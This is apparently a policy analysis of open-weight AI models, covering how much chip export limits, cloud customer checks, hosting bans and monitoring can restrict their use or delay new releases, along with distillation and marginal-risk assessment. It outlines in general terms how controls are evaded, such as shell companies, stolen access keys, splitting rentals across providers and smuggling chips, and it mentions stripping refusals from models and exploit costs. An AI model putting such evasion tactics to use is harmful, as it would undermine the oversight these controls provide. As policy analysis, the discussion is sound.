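Gains after release sometimes matter little because another model soon passes the improved one or already scores higher. Stable Beluga 2 held the record for only 105 days before Yi-34B passed it. Kimi K2 Thinking improved on Kimi K2 by 5.0 points but did not raise the floor, because Qwen3-235B Thinking already scored slightly higher. An old model that benefits from a new technique also seldom catches up, because the technique works on new models too.

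But the next release is often the same weights with more training. All four models that set open-weight ECI records in 2025 were further-trained versions of models their developers had already released: R1, its May update, Qwen3-235B Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek kept training the V3 weights through several versions, and by December 2025 the result scored 13.3 ECI points higher than the original, which equals the floor's entire rise over the period. By Epoch AI's estimates, it took about a quarter more compute than V3 itself, or roughly five million dollars' worth at the prices above.

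These gains came from the original developers, who had their own data, unpublished intermediate versions and experienced staff. Stable Beluga 2 is the only ECI record that an outside company set by fine-tuning someone else's model, and it dates from 2023, when developers did less fine-tuning themselves. Outsiders today probably have less room for easy improvement. It is hard to establish how much less, because Epoch AI lists several later outside versions of Llama models without ECI scores, including one that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Someone who fine-tunes a model for an attack also has no reason to submit it for testing.

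The objection is also weaker for a single domain than for general capability. An attacker who needs one skill can train a model for that skill alone, and a general index may not reflect the improvement. The objection also assumes that large new models will keep arriving. If chip limits delayed them, or if developers stopped publishing, the floor would rise mainly through further training of weights already released. The V3 series shows that such training can produce a year's worth of progress.

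## What chip and cloud controls can still do about a released model

The French company Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, according to *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (Spider's Web, 2026). It published the weights on 29 October 2026, and a compressed version runs on four chips of the same generation, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Limits on training come too late to affect a finished model, but running it still requires hardware, so chip and cloud rules may affect who can use it and how much.

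Compute controls can do a good deal to limit the scale at which someone uses a released model, meaning how many copies they can run, how fast and for how long. They do little to limit access, meaning whether someone can run the model at all, because one copy needs so few chips.

With 1.05 trillion weights, Mistral Large 4 is a useful example of what a large open-weight model needs, though Kimi K3 is more than twice as big. Mistral Large 4 doesn't set the general capability floor. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, ranks it fifth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' general index.

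### The memory for one copy

At 4 bits per weight, the weights take up

1.05 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 × 10^9 bytes, or 525 GB.

A standard server with eight H100s has 8 × 80 = 640 GB of chip memory, so the weights fit with 115 GB to spare.

The official 4-bit file is larger, at about 610 GB. Four bits can express only 16 values, so Nvidia's format adds a one-byte scaling factor for every 16 weights. That raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the total to about 590 GB. The remaining 20 GB or so presumably comes from parts of the model that Mistral kept at higher precision.

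The model also needs working memory, mostly for a cache of intermediate results that grows with each token of a conversation. Solaiman and colleagues suggest allowing about 20% on top of the weights, or 122 GB here. Eight H100s can hold the official file with only 30 GB left over, so a user who wants long conversations would need newer chips or a smaller file.

| Version of Mistral Large 4 | Size | Hardware that holds it |
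|---|---|---|
| Official, 8-bit | over 1 TB | eight H200s (1,128 GB), with little room to spare |
| Official, 4-bit | about 610 GB | four B200s, or eight H100s for short conversations |
| Community, about 2-bit | 298–378 GB | one Mac with 512 GB |
| Community, about 1-bit | 233 GB | one Mac with 512 GB |

The model uses only about 50 billion of its weights for each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it has 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses four of them at each step, plus one that is always active. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

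Lautier points out that no Mac has enough memory for the official version. Spider's Web reports that the Hugging Face team still ran the model on a 512 GB Mac at about 15 tokens per second. The team must therefore have used one of the smaller, heavily compressed versions. Apple sold that machine for about $9,500 when it launched in 2025. Lautier found no public measurement of how much the compression reduces the model's quality, so a Mac owner may get a noticeably weaker model than the one in the benchmarks.

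### One copy and ten thousand copies

At 15 tokens per second, the Mac generates about 1.3 million tokens a day. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens on its own service, so the same output would cost $2.72 there. AISI's long simulated cyberattack uses 100 million tokens, which would take the Mac 77 days if it had to generate them all. The attack would probably take less time, since a model reads tokens faster than it generates them, but it would still be slow.

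A rented server is faster and far more expensive. Eight H100s cost about $1,075 a day at the 2024 price that Sastry and colleagues used, $5.60 per chip-hour. This is a rough figure because rental prices change a lot. On Mistral's service, generating 40 tokens per second continuously costs about $7 a day, excluding the charge for input.

Most of that difference comes from sharing servers among customers. To produce a token, a chip has to read the relevant weights from its memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A busy host reads them once and applies them to many customers' conversations at the same time. Someone who runs a private copy for one conversation pays for the whole server and leaves most of its capacity idle.

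Sharing also makes "ten thousand copies" ambiguous. It could mean ten thousand private servers, which need 80,000 H100s and would cost $2 billion at early-2025 prices, or ten thousand simultaneous conversations, which may need only one rack. Nvidia reports that its GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, generates over 5 million tokens per second per megawatt with Mistral Large 3, the previous model, at 40 tokens per second per user. Ten thousand users at that speed need 400,000 tokens per second, which takes about 80 kilowatts. Mistral Large 4 uses about a quarter more weights per token, so it would need roughly 100 kilowatts, still less than the rack draws at full load.

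| | One conversation | Ten thousand conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A private eight-H100 server for each | 8 chips, $200,000 | 80,000 chips, $2 billion |
| Shared chips, on Nvidia's figures | 4 chips at minimum | about 72 chips |
| Mistral's service, output only | $7 a day | $73,000 a day |

Nvidia's figure is a seller's best case and holds only if conversations are fairly short. Autonomous agents keep long records of their work in the cache. Solaiman and colleagues put the cache for one maximum-length conversation with Llama 3.1 405B at 123 GB. Ten thousand such conversations would fill the memory of more than 15,000 H100s. Newer designs need much less memory. Nvidia says DeepSeek V4's cache is 90% smaller than DeepSeek-V3.2's. Ten thousand agents would therefore realistically need somewhere between one rack and thousands of chips.

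The November 2026 export rule applies to access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. A 72-chip rack has the raw speed of roughly 180 H100s, so by Nvidia's figures a customer could run tens of thousands of short conversations without reaching the limit. Compute controls can limit the scale at which a released model is used, but the US government wrote this rule with training in mind, and its threshold is rather high for limiting use.

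### Which harms need scale

Someone who wants help with one dangerous laboratory procedure needs only one copy of the model for a few days or weeks, so limits on scale don't stop them.

Limiting an attacker's computing power can still limit how many software flaws they find with a released model, because more attempts produce more results. At Epoch AI's figure of roughly $1,000 per working Firefox exploit with GLM-5.3, a thousand exploits would cost about $1 million. An attacker with a tenth of the computing power gets about a tenth of the exploits in the same time, or takes ten times as long to get the same number. That delay is useful if software companies fix the flaws in the meantime.

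Tse and colleagues worry about large volumes of unlabelled text, images and video being used for phishing, disinformation and manipulation. These harms need scale, but many don't need a model with a trillion weights. A small model on a gaming PC can write a convincing phishing email, and chip rules aimed at data centres don't affect it. Limits on scale are therefore most useful against projects that need many copies of a very capable model, such as a state's automated hacking programme, and few criminals attempt anything that large.

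### Export limits

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is released if they apply at the right chokepoints. The chip is the obvious chokepoint for inference.

Export limits mainly reach states and large companies in the countries they name. They reduce the total number of chips there, so any chips used to run a released model have to be taken from training or other services. A government can still find eight chips for a secret project, or eight thousand if the project matters enough. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the evidence suggests that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, though they did not stop DeepSeek from developing highly competitive open-weight models. It adds that more efficient inference weakens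 the controls further by making AI available on more kinds of device.

States and companies get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making their own. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an opinion piece, mentions reports that a Chinese developer trained a leading model on domestic chips. If that is right, such chips can probably run one too, since running a model is less demanding on hardware than training it.

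Export limits on chips barely affect an individual or a criminal group, because they depend mostly on the country a chip is going to. American rules also restrict some uses, such as military intelligence, but someone selling a Mac or a used server in France is unlikely to ask a criminal what it is for. In a restricted country, a gang needs to smuggle only one server, while a company that wants to serve millions of people needs a regular supply.

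### Customer checks

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, argues that the debate focuses too much on denying chips and too little on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. This criticism has some merit, because most people who want to run a trillion-weight model will rent computing power, and a cloud firm can ask them to identify themselves.

Customer checks work best on legitimate firms, which operate under their real names and have something to lose. They also deter individuals who won't commit fraud to get a server. Criminal groups can get around them with shell companies, stolen payment cards or other people's accounts. Solaiman and colleagues list other ways around them, including stolen or leaked access keys and misuse of the free credits that cloud firms give new customers. A state can set up a respectable front company, or avoid the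 checks by using its own data centres.

The checks are also weaker for inference than for training. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so its owner can't easily divide it among suppliers. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so an attacker who wants a thousand chips for inference can rent ten from each of a hundred firms, and no firm sees a large customer. To expose the pattern, the firms would have to pool their records or report small rentals to a government.

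Regulators could lower the threshold to a single eight-chip server. The rule would then cover people who rent hardware to run the model, but it would also cover university departments, start-ups and many other harmless customers. It would not affect people who run the model on a Mac.

### Refusing to host a model

A ban on hosting a particular model is easy to apply to managed hosts, which run the model themselves and sell its answers, so they always know which model they are serving. It is hard to apply to firms that only rent out servers, because they may not know which files their customers load.

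According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly weighing trade restrictions on Moonshot and an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

A hosting ban would affect many people. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a large service that passes requests to different models. Individuals and small firms would be affected most, because they are the least able to run a big model themselves. Nearly all of them use the models for ordinary work.

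People who badly want the model can get around a ban by using a host in another country, renting a bare server and loading the weights, or persuading a careless host to accept an altered version under a new name. A criminal group could do any of these, and a state needs no outside host. Larger firms would mostly obey, or run the model on their own machines if the law still allowed it.

Mistral keeps limited control over who can sell access to Large 4. Its licence lets anyone use and modify the model for free, but a company that sells access to it needs a separate commercial agreement, which Mistral could presumably refuse to a host with poor safeguards. The threat of refusal gives Mistral leverage over a company like Microsoft, the first cloud firm to offer the model, but it doesn't stop someone who ignores licences.

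### Watching large inference workloads

A cloud firm can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. This may be enough to tell a training run from inference. The firm would struggle to tell harmful inference from legitimate inference, because ten thousand copies of a model writing phishing messages would look much like the same number answering customer complaints.

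To distinguish them, somebody has to read the requests and answers. Managed hosts can do this as far as privacy law and their customers allow. A firm that rents out servers would have to inspect what its customers run on them, which many businesses would refuse, especially those that chose an open-weight model to keep their data private.

Monitoring could still help by prompting cloud firms to question suspicious customers. If a new customer with no visible business runs a thousand chips day and night, the cloud firm can ask why and suspend the account if the answer is poor. This would catch careless criminals and some firms. More careful ones would spread the work over many accounts or run it slowly. Individuals would rarely use enough chips to attract attention, and states would again use their own data centers.

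### If every new chip ran only approved weights

All four levers leave gaps, so consider a hypothetical control with almost none. Suppose that from tomorrow every new AI chip in the world can run only weights that a regulator has approved, that nobody can defeat this lock, and that Mistral Large 4 isn't approved. No such system exists, and it would be very difficult to build, since a chip would have to detect a forbidden model among all the other arithmetic it does. Even then, the lock's effect would depend on what the chips already in use could still run.

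Existing chips could run Mistral Large 4 exactly as before, because the model file never grows. Nvidia's model card *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists the A100 among the chips that can run the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 3 on a single server. The A100 dates from 2020 and the model from December 2025.

For illustration, take an existing stock of ten million H100s, enough for 1.25 million eight-chip servers. (This is a round number and not an estimate.) If owners retire a constant share r of the servers each year, the number left after t years is

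N(t) = 1,250,000 × (1 − r)^t.

| Share retired each year | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years until fewer than 10,000 remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 738,000 | 436,000 | 152,000 | 46 |
| 20% | 410,000 | 134,000 | 14,000 | 22 |
| 40% | 97,000 | 7,600 | 46 | 9.5 |

The retirement rate matters much more than the starting number of chips, but it is hard to know. If 20% of chips were retired each year, starting with ten times as many would postpone the last column by only about ten years.

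Data centres mostly replace working chips because new ones are cheaper to run. Nvidia claims that GB200 systems deliver up to ten times the performance of the H200 on Mistral Large 3. A commercial host can't ignore a difference like that, but someone with one old server can, since eight H100s draw up to about 10 kilowatts, which costs about a dollar an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The lock would also lead companies content with approved models to sell their old chips. Those chips would be cheap at first, and people who wanted unapproved models would buy and maintain them.

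The 46-year figure is almost certainly too long, because chips fail more often as they age and spare parts run out. A government could also buy up old chips to reduce the supply faster, but the owners who refused to sell would include the ones it worried about most.

So even this extreme control would take years to reduce the scale of use much, and perhaps decades to end access. It would also have to cover far more than data-centre chips. If it left out new Macs and ordinary servers with plenty of memory, people could keep running the compressed files slowly for as long as anyone made such machines.

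### The same file and the same capability

The thought experiment keeps the model fixed. The cost of running that model falls when hardware gets cheaper, serving software improves, or someone compresses the file further. The cost of a given level of capability falls faster, because newer models can reach the same level with fewer weights and less computation.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year. After accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attribute roughly a threefold improvement each year to better algorithms. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Both gains depend largely on someone training a new model, and the Llama 3.1 405B model that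 people downloaded in 2024 is still too large for a gaming PC.

Suppose that in the locked-chip world, owners retire 20% of the old chips each year. If the remaining chips run a fixed model file, their total output falls to 0.8 times its previous level every year, apart from any gains in software. But if developers keep publishing unapproved weights, and each year's models need a third of the computing power for the same capability, the old stock's output at that capability is multiplied by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 every year. Owners would have to retire two-thirds of the chips every year just to keep that output level.

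Algorithms may not keep improving at that rate, and a small model can't always replace a large one. Still, the calculation shows how much the effectiveness of a limit on scale depends on what people publish next.

The claim that a released model is beyond compute control is therefore mostly right about who can run it, but wrong about how many copies they can run. Anyone who can get a few suitable chips, or a single expensive desktop computer, can run the model, and no existing or proposed control would change that soon. People who can't get the hardware depend on a host that may turn them away. Running large numbers of copies still takes chips and electricity, which governments can find and limit. Those limits work best against large firms and states, and they weaken whenever someone publishes a model that does the same work with less compute.

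## What compute controls can do about the next release

The public capability floor can't fall, but the speed at which it rises can change. For any level of capability x, let T(x) be the date on which somebody first publishes weights that reach it. No control alters the dates that have already passed. A control on compute might postpone the later ones, and the argument that it does is short:

1. A model that sets a new record needs a lot of training compute.
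2. Governments can restrict that compute.
3. Restrictions therefore make the floor rise more slowly.

Both premises need qualifying, the first one heavily.

### How much compute the records took

Outsiders can estimate training compute from two numbers that developers often publish. Each token of training text costs about six operations for every weight the model uses on it, so

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens.

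*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10^24 operations. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for some models that set open-weight records.

| Open-weight record | ECI | Training compute (10^24 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 129.1 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | 3.3 |
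| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.9 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 142.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 145.8 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 146.5 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 148.2 | 5.8 |

Kimi K2.5 scores 19 points higher than Llama 3.1-405B and took less than a sixth of the compute. It also scores slightly higher than Grok 4, a hosted model that xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels that estimate speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Grok 4 would still have taken far more compute.

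Much of Llama's higher training compute comes from its design. By the formula above, Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, nearly the same number as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights on every token, while Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion. Developers have since added reasoning training, which raised scores a great deal with little compute.

So a new record doesn't need more compute than the last one. The table doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because its models come from different dates and their developers used different methods. A more accurate premise is that capability depends on effective compute, E = A × C, where C is the training compute and A measures how much the developer's methods get out of each operation. Restrictions act directly on C, but the floor can keep rising as A increases.

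Between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5, the training compute of record-setting open-weight models grew about 1.7-fold a year. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and ECI points rise with the logarithm of E. Growth in compute then accounts for ln 1.7 ÷ (ln 1.7 + ln 3), or about a third, of the rise in the floor. On these rough assumptions, if a control had frozen training compute at DeepSeek-V3's level, the floor would have risen about two-thirds as fast, and a year's gains would have taken about 18 months.

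That is probably an underestimate, because developers also need compute to find better methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, and that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) spend much more on them than on final training runs. A chip shortage therefore slows the growth of A as well.

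### What this does to thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Biden's rescinded executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. Llama 3.1-405B used nearly four times the European threshold in training. The six later models in the table all score higher but fall below that threshold. None of the seven reaches 10^26.

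DeepSeek V4-Pro comes very close to the European threshold. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the V4 models, gives 49 billion active weights and "more than 32T" training tokens. The estimate is 9.7 × 10^24 operations if the true number is 33 trillion tokens, and about 10^25 if it is 34 trillion. A 3% difference in the amount of text therefore decides which side of the threshold the model falls on. That difference is well within the error of the six-operations formula, which ignores reinforcement learning. A developer that wanted to stay under the threshold could stop training a little early, though nothing suggests that DeepSeek did so.

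A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations takes about 10^24 two years later. To keep covering it, regulators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring in more harmless models. Regulators can still use a compute threshold to decide which training runs deserve a closer look, but it is a poor guide to whether publishing a model would raise the floor.

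However, the next record-setting models may take more compute to train. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report released with the weights, K3 has 104 billion active weights. Its training would pass 10^25 operations after 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Kimi K2 had. It would reach about 2 × 10^25 with as much text as DeepSeek used for V4, and would need an implausible 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

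Moonshot deliberately made K3 larger. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company reasoned that open-weight developers had made quick progress on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning but had barely increased the scale of the original training, and most were stuck at about a trillion weights. If they all kept refining models of that size, their gap to the best closed models would keep widening. Better methods also mattered, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, claims that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. But thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, attributes many of the gains to size and expects that Moonshot won't be able to repeat the increase for a while. If he is right, compute matters more for the next record than it did for those of 2025.

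### Whether export limits hold Chinese developers back

Chinese companies have set most of the recent records, so the second premise is largely about American export limits. There is plenty of evidence that these companies are short of compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Tang Jie, whom Epoch describes as Zhipu's chief executive, said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. After K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the compute to serve them.

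It is harder to show that export limits caused the shortage. Epoch compares spending, and a company with a tenth of Anthropic's budget would have less compute even if it could buy any chip. Moonshot's pause came after a sudden rush of customers, which can overwhelm a company in any country. Epoch does cite export controls and China's lag in making its own chips as reasons to expect the gap to grow. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but is much less sure about the longer run, when China may make more chips itself.

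K3 also does not settle what compute controls can do about the next release. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* (2026) cites a Bank of America note arguing that K3 shows large-scale training and better design can bring big gains despite compute constraints. Moonshot's announcement mentions tests on Nvidia's H20 and L20, chips made for the Chinese market under the export rules, and on processors from another, unnamed vendor. These tests don't establish which chips Moonshot used to train K3, because a company can test software on one kind of chip and train its model on another.

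By 22 July, six days after Kimi K3's launch, White House science director Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. If the accusation is true, K3 shows that export limits can be evaded, but it is little guide to what a developer could do if they held. If it is false, Moonshot came within months of the frontier on chips it was allowed to use, which is worse for export limits because better enforcement wouldn't help. The accusation appeared in a social-media post, which isn't enough to establish whether it is true.

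The rule of November 2026 addresses chips abroad and is too recent to have affected any model now public. Its limit is roughly 750 H100s, which perform about 7 × 10^24 operations a year at the chip speeds that Sastry and colleagues assumed. A developer that relied on such a cluster alone could match the training compute of Kimi K2.5 in ten months, but a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, a plausible size for K3, would take almost three years. The rule therefore has the most effect on the kind of scaling up that Moonshot says open-weight developers need. How much it delays them depends on what other chips they have.

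Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. This objection has some force against export controls as an industrial strategy. But the article grants that controls may buy time, which is all that a control on the next release could do about the capability floor.

A stronger objection is that export limits apply only to some countries, while the floor depends on developers everywhere. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026. Without Chinese models, Ergo or something better would have set the floor, so the floor would have been at most 84 days further behind. The difference would have been greater before Ergo's release two days earlier. The calculation also assumes that Amazon learned nothing from Chinese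 models, which is doubtful given how much Chinese developers publish. Still, it suggests that even a completely successful blockade of Chinese developers might now delay the floor by months rather than years, as long as American companies keep releasing open-weight models.

China's own government could affect the next release more directly. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Beijing is reportedly weighing export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. Such a rule would stop the release however much compute the developer had.

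### Learning from hosted models

A developer short of compute can also benefit from training that a developer with more compute has already done. In distillation, it sends large numbers of requests to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. (In the original, stricter sense, the student model also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which hosted services generally don't reveal in full.) Anyone who can pay for access or evade a ban can obtain some of the results of expensive training this way, and chip limits do nothing to stop it.

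In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Fox News reported that the campaign used about 24,000 fake accounts. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and at least 10 million to MiniMax. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee. In April, a White House memo alleged a deliberate campaign using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, ASIS International reported. The Chinese Embassy called the claims pure slander, according to PC Gamer. In his July post, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build K3.

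The allegations are much more specific about how many requests the companies sent than about what they gained. An Anthropic representative told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic couldn't give a precise figure. The claims also rest on Anthropic's own account records.

Labs could collect enough distilled answers to improve the last stages of training considerably, but not enough to replace the first stages. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. Using Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, it estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion. On the same assumption, Moonshot could have collected 34 billion, which is eight times the amount DeepSeek needed but only 0.2% of the text in Kimi K2's original training.

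The dates also limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Because of the June shutdown, ordinary users had Fable for less than three weeks before Moonshot launched K3. K3's knowledge reportedly stops in early 2026, so its original training probably ended before Fable was available. A few weeks are enough to collect several billion tokens and fine-tune on them, but most of K3 must have come from elsewhere. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that several experts doubted distillation could explain K3's abilities.

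The Decoder suggests that K3's poor results in cyberattack and mathematics could point to distillation. This could plausibly explain the cyberattack results, because hosted models refuse many hacking requests and a model trained on their outputs can't copy answers they don't give. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows a similar pattern. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with an average of four months for the best open-weight models on general capability earlier in the year. But refusals don't explain the weakness in mathematics, and open-weight models may instead be worse at long, difficult reasoning, which would produce the same results.

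### How much of the lag distillation explains

The best evidence on how much compute distillation saves comes from R1's smaller offspring. On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, distillation was worth several times the original training compute, and on the mathematics benchmark MATH it was worth orders of magnitude more. Such a wide spread suggests that the method works best on narrow skills. The benefit also shrinks with the size of the student:

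| Model | Active weights | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

For broad capability, Epoch AI looks at Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. Epoch concludes, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

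That guess fits the measured lag fairly well. If the leading companies' training compute grows fourfold a year and everyone's methods improve threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year. A developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would then be ln 10 ÷ ln 12 = 0.93 years behind, or about 11 months. The general lags measured in 2026 are mostly between four and eight months, which corresponds to a 2.3- to 5.2-fold gap in effective compute. Something must account for the remaining two- to fourfold difference, and distillation is a good candidate.

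On the same assumptions, if distillation accounts for a factor of three, stopping it completely would add about five months to the lag. The addition would be about three months for a factor of two and eight months for a factor of five. Distillation would account for less if other factors explain some of the apparent catching up. Part of it may be tuning to benchmarks. Companies also copy each other's methods without using each other's models, as several did within months of OpenAI's o1. SemiAnalysis describes the gap as moving in cycles, in which a leading company finds a new way to make progress and the others work out how it did so.

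Distillation can help a developer catch up, but it offers no obvious way to surpass the teacher model. The developer also still needs compute, because a model that reasons well across many tasks usually requires its own large-scale reinforcement learning. How far the floor rises therefore depends partly on which hosted models developers can buy access to. If a leading company limited its best model to selected customers, as OpenAI has done with GPT-6 Cyber, other developers could not distill from it, and chip limits would have more effect.

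### If all large training stopped today

If every government signed a treaty in December 2026 that ended all large training runs, and everyone obeyed it, the capability floor would stay at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People could still remove the refusals from published models, use GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into exploits, and use Kimi K3 to attempt network attacks. The chips now in use would be more than enough for this.

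The floor could keep rising under the treaty, which would freeze only the frontier above it. A company that published the weights of a finished hosted model, or lost them to a thief, would raise the floor to that model's level without any new training. If hosted models stayed on sale, distillation could also raise the floor with little compute. Fine-tuning K3 on 34 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 operations. Full fine-tuning of a model that size needs the memory of roughly 280 H100s, which would finish the run in three days at the same assumed speed.

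Reasoning training takes more compute, but still little compared with the caps a treaty might set. The extra training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 used about 2 × 10^23 operations, which 100 H100s could perform in 11 weeks. A cap of 10^25 operations per run would permit this, as well as every record in the table above from DeepSeek-V3 onwards. To keep the floor from rising, the treaty would need a separate, far lower cap on further training of existing weights, and inspectors would have to keep track of clusters of about a hundred chips.

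The best-known draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that argues superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the number of operations in a training run, track AI chips to verify that members respect the cap, and restrict dangerous research. The research limits matter because every improvement in methods lets a developer do more under the same cap.

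The draft would halt dangerous advances "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications", which leaves existing models in use by default. The word "safe" allows for exceptions, and the coalition could make a company switch off a hosted model, but private copies of a published model would keep working. MIRI argues elsewhere that the agreement doesn't need every country to join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect violations. This argument is more convincing for a new training run, which needs thousands of chips, than for someone running a model they have already downloaded.

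A second draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes itself as an illustration by people who are not policymakers. Both drafts aim to prevent superintelligence, which no published model has reached, so the weights already in circulation don't defeat their purpose. A government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would get less from either treaty. The capability floor would no longer rise rapidly, but the government would still have to defend against everything people can do with the models of 2026.

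## Judging a release by what is already public

Compute controls can delay the next open-weight model, but someone still has to decide whether to release a finished one. Much of the argument over that decision is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of the models and tools already available. If criminals can already download a model that writes good exploits, a second one that is no better gives them almost nothing new, so withholding it protects almost nobody.

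If R(B) is the risk when people have the set of tools B, the marginal risk of releasing a model m is R(B with m) − R(B). This difference depends heavily on which tools B includes.

### Where the argument came from

The idea entered the debate on open weights largely through a position paper by 25 researchers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, objected that studies of misuse often described what an open-weight model could do without asking what people could do without it. A model that gives accurate facts about dangerous pathogens adds little if the same facts are on Wikipedia. They proposed six steps for assessing a risk:

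1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven misuse studies against its risk assessment framework and found that only one covered every step. It adds that the other six weren't necessarily wrong, only insufficient on their own to establish an added risk.

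They tried the method on two harms and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the models too, and nobody had evidence of criminals succeeding with open-weight models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image generators can be tuned to a particular victim and run on a phone or laptop, where no company's safeguards apply.

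The first of these judgements no longer holds up well. It assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. GLM-5.3 produced its Firefox exploits in a test rather than a crime, but any new assessment would have to start with them.

NTIA adopted marginal risk in its 2024 report, after commenters as different as Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had recommended it. The agency counts a risk from published weights as marginal only if it is greater than each of three others: the risk from hosted models, the risk from smaller models and other technology such as search engines, and the risk from weights that are already public. A developer can therefore rebut a claim of marginal risk by showing that it fails any one of these comparisons.

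NTIA also warns that it is unwise to distribute an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist. It adds that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

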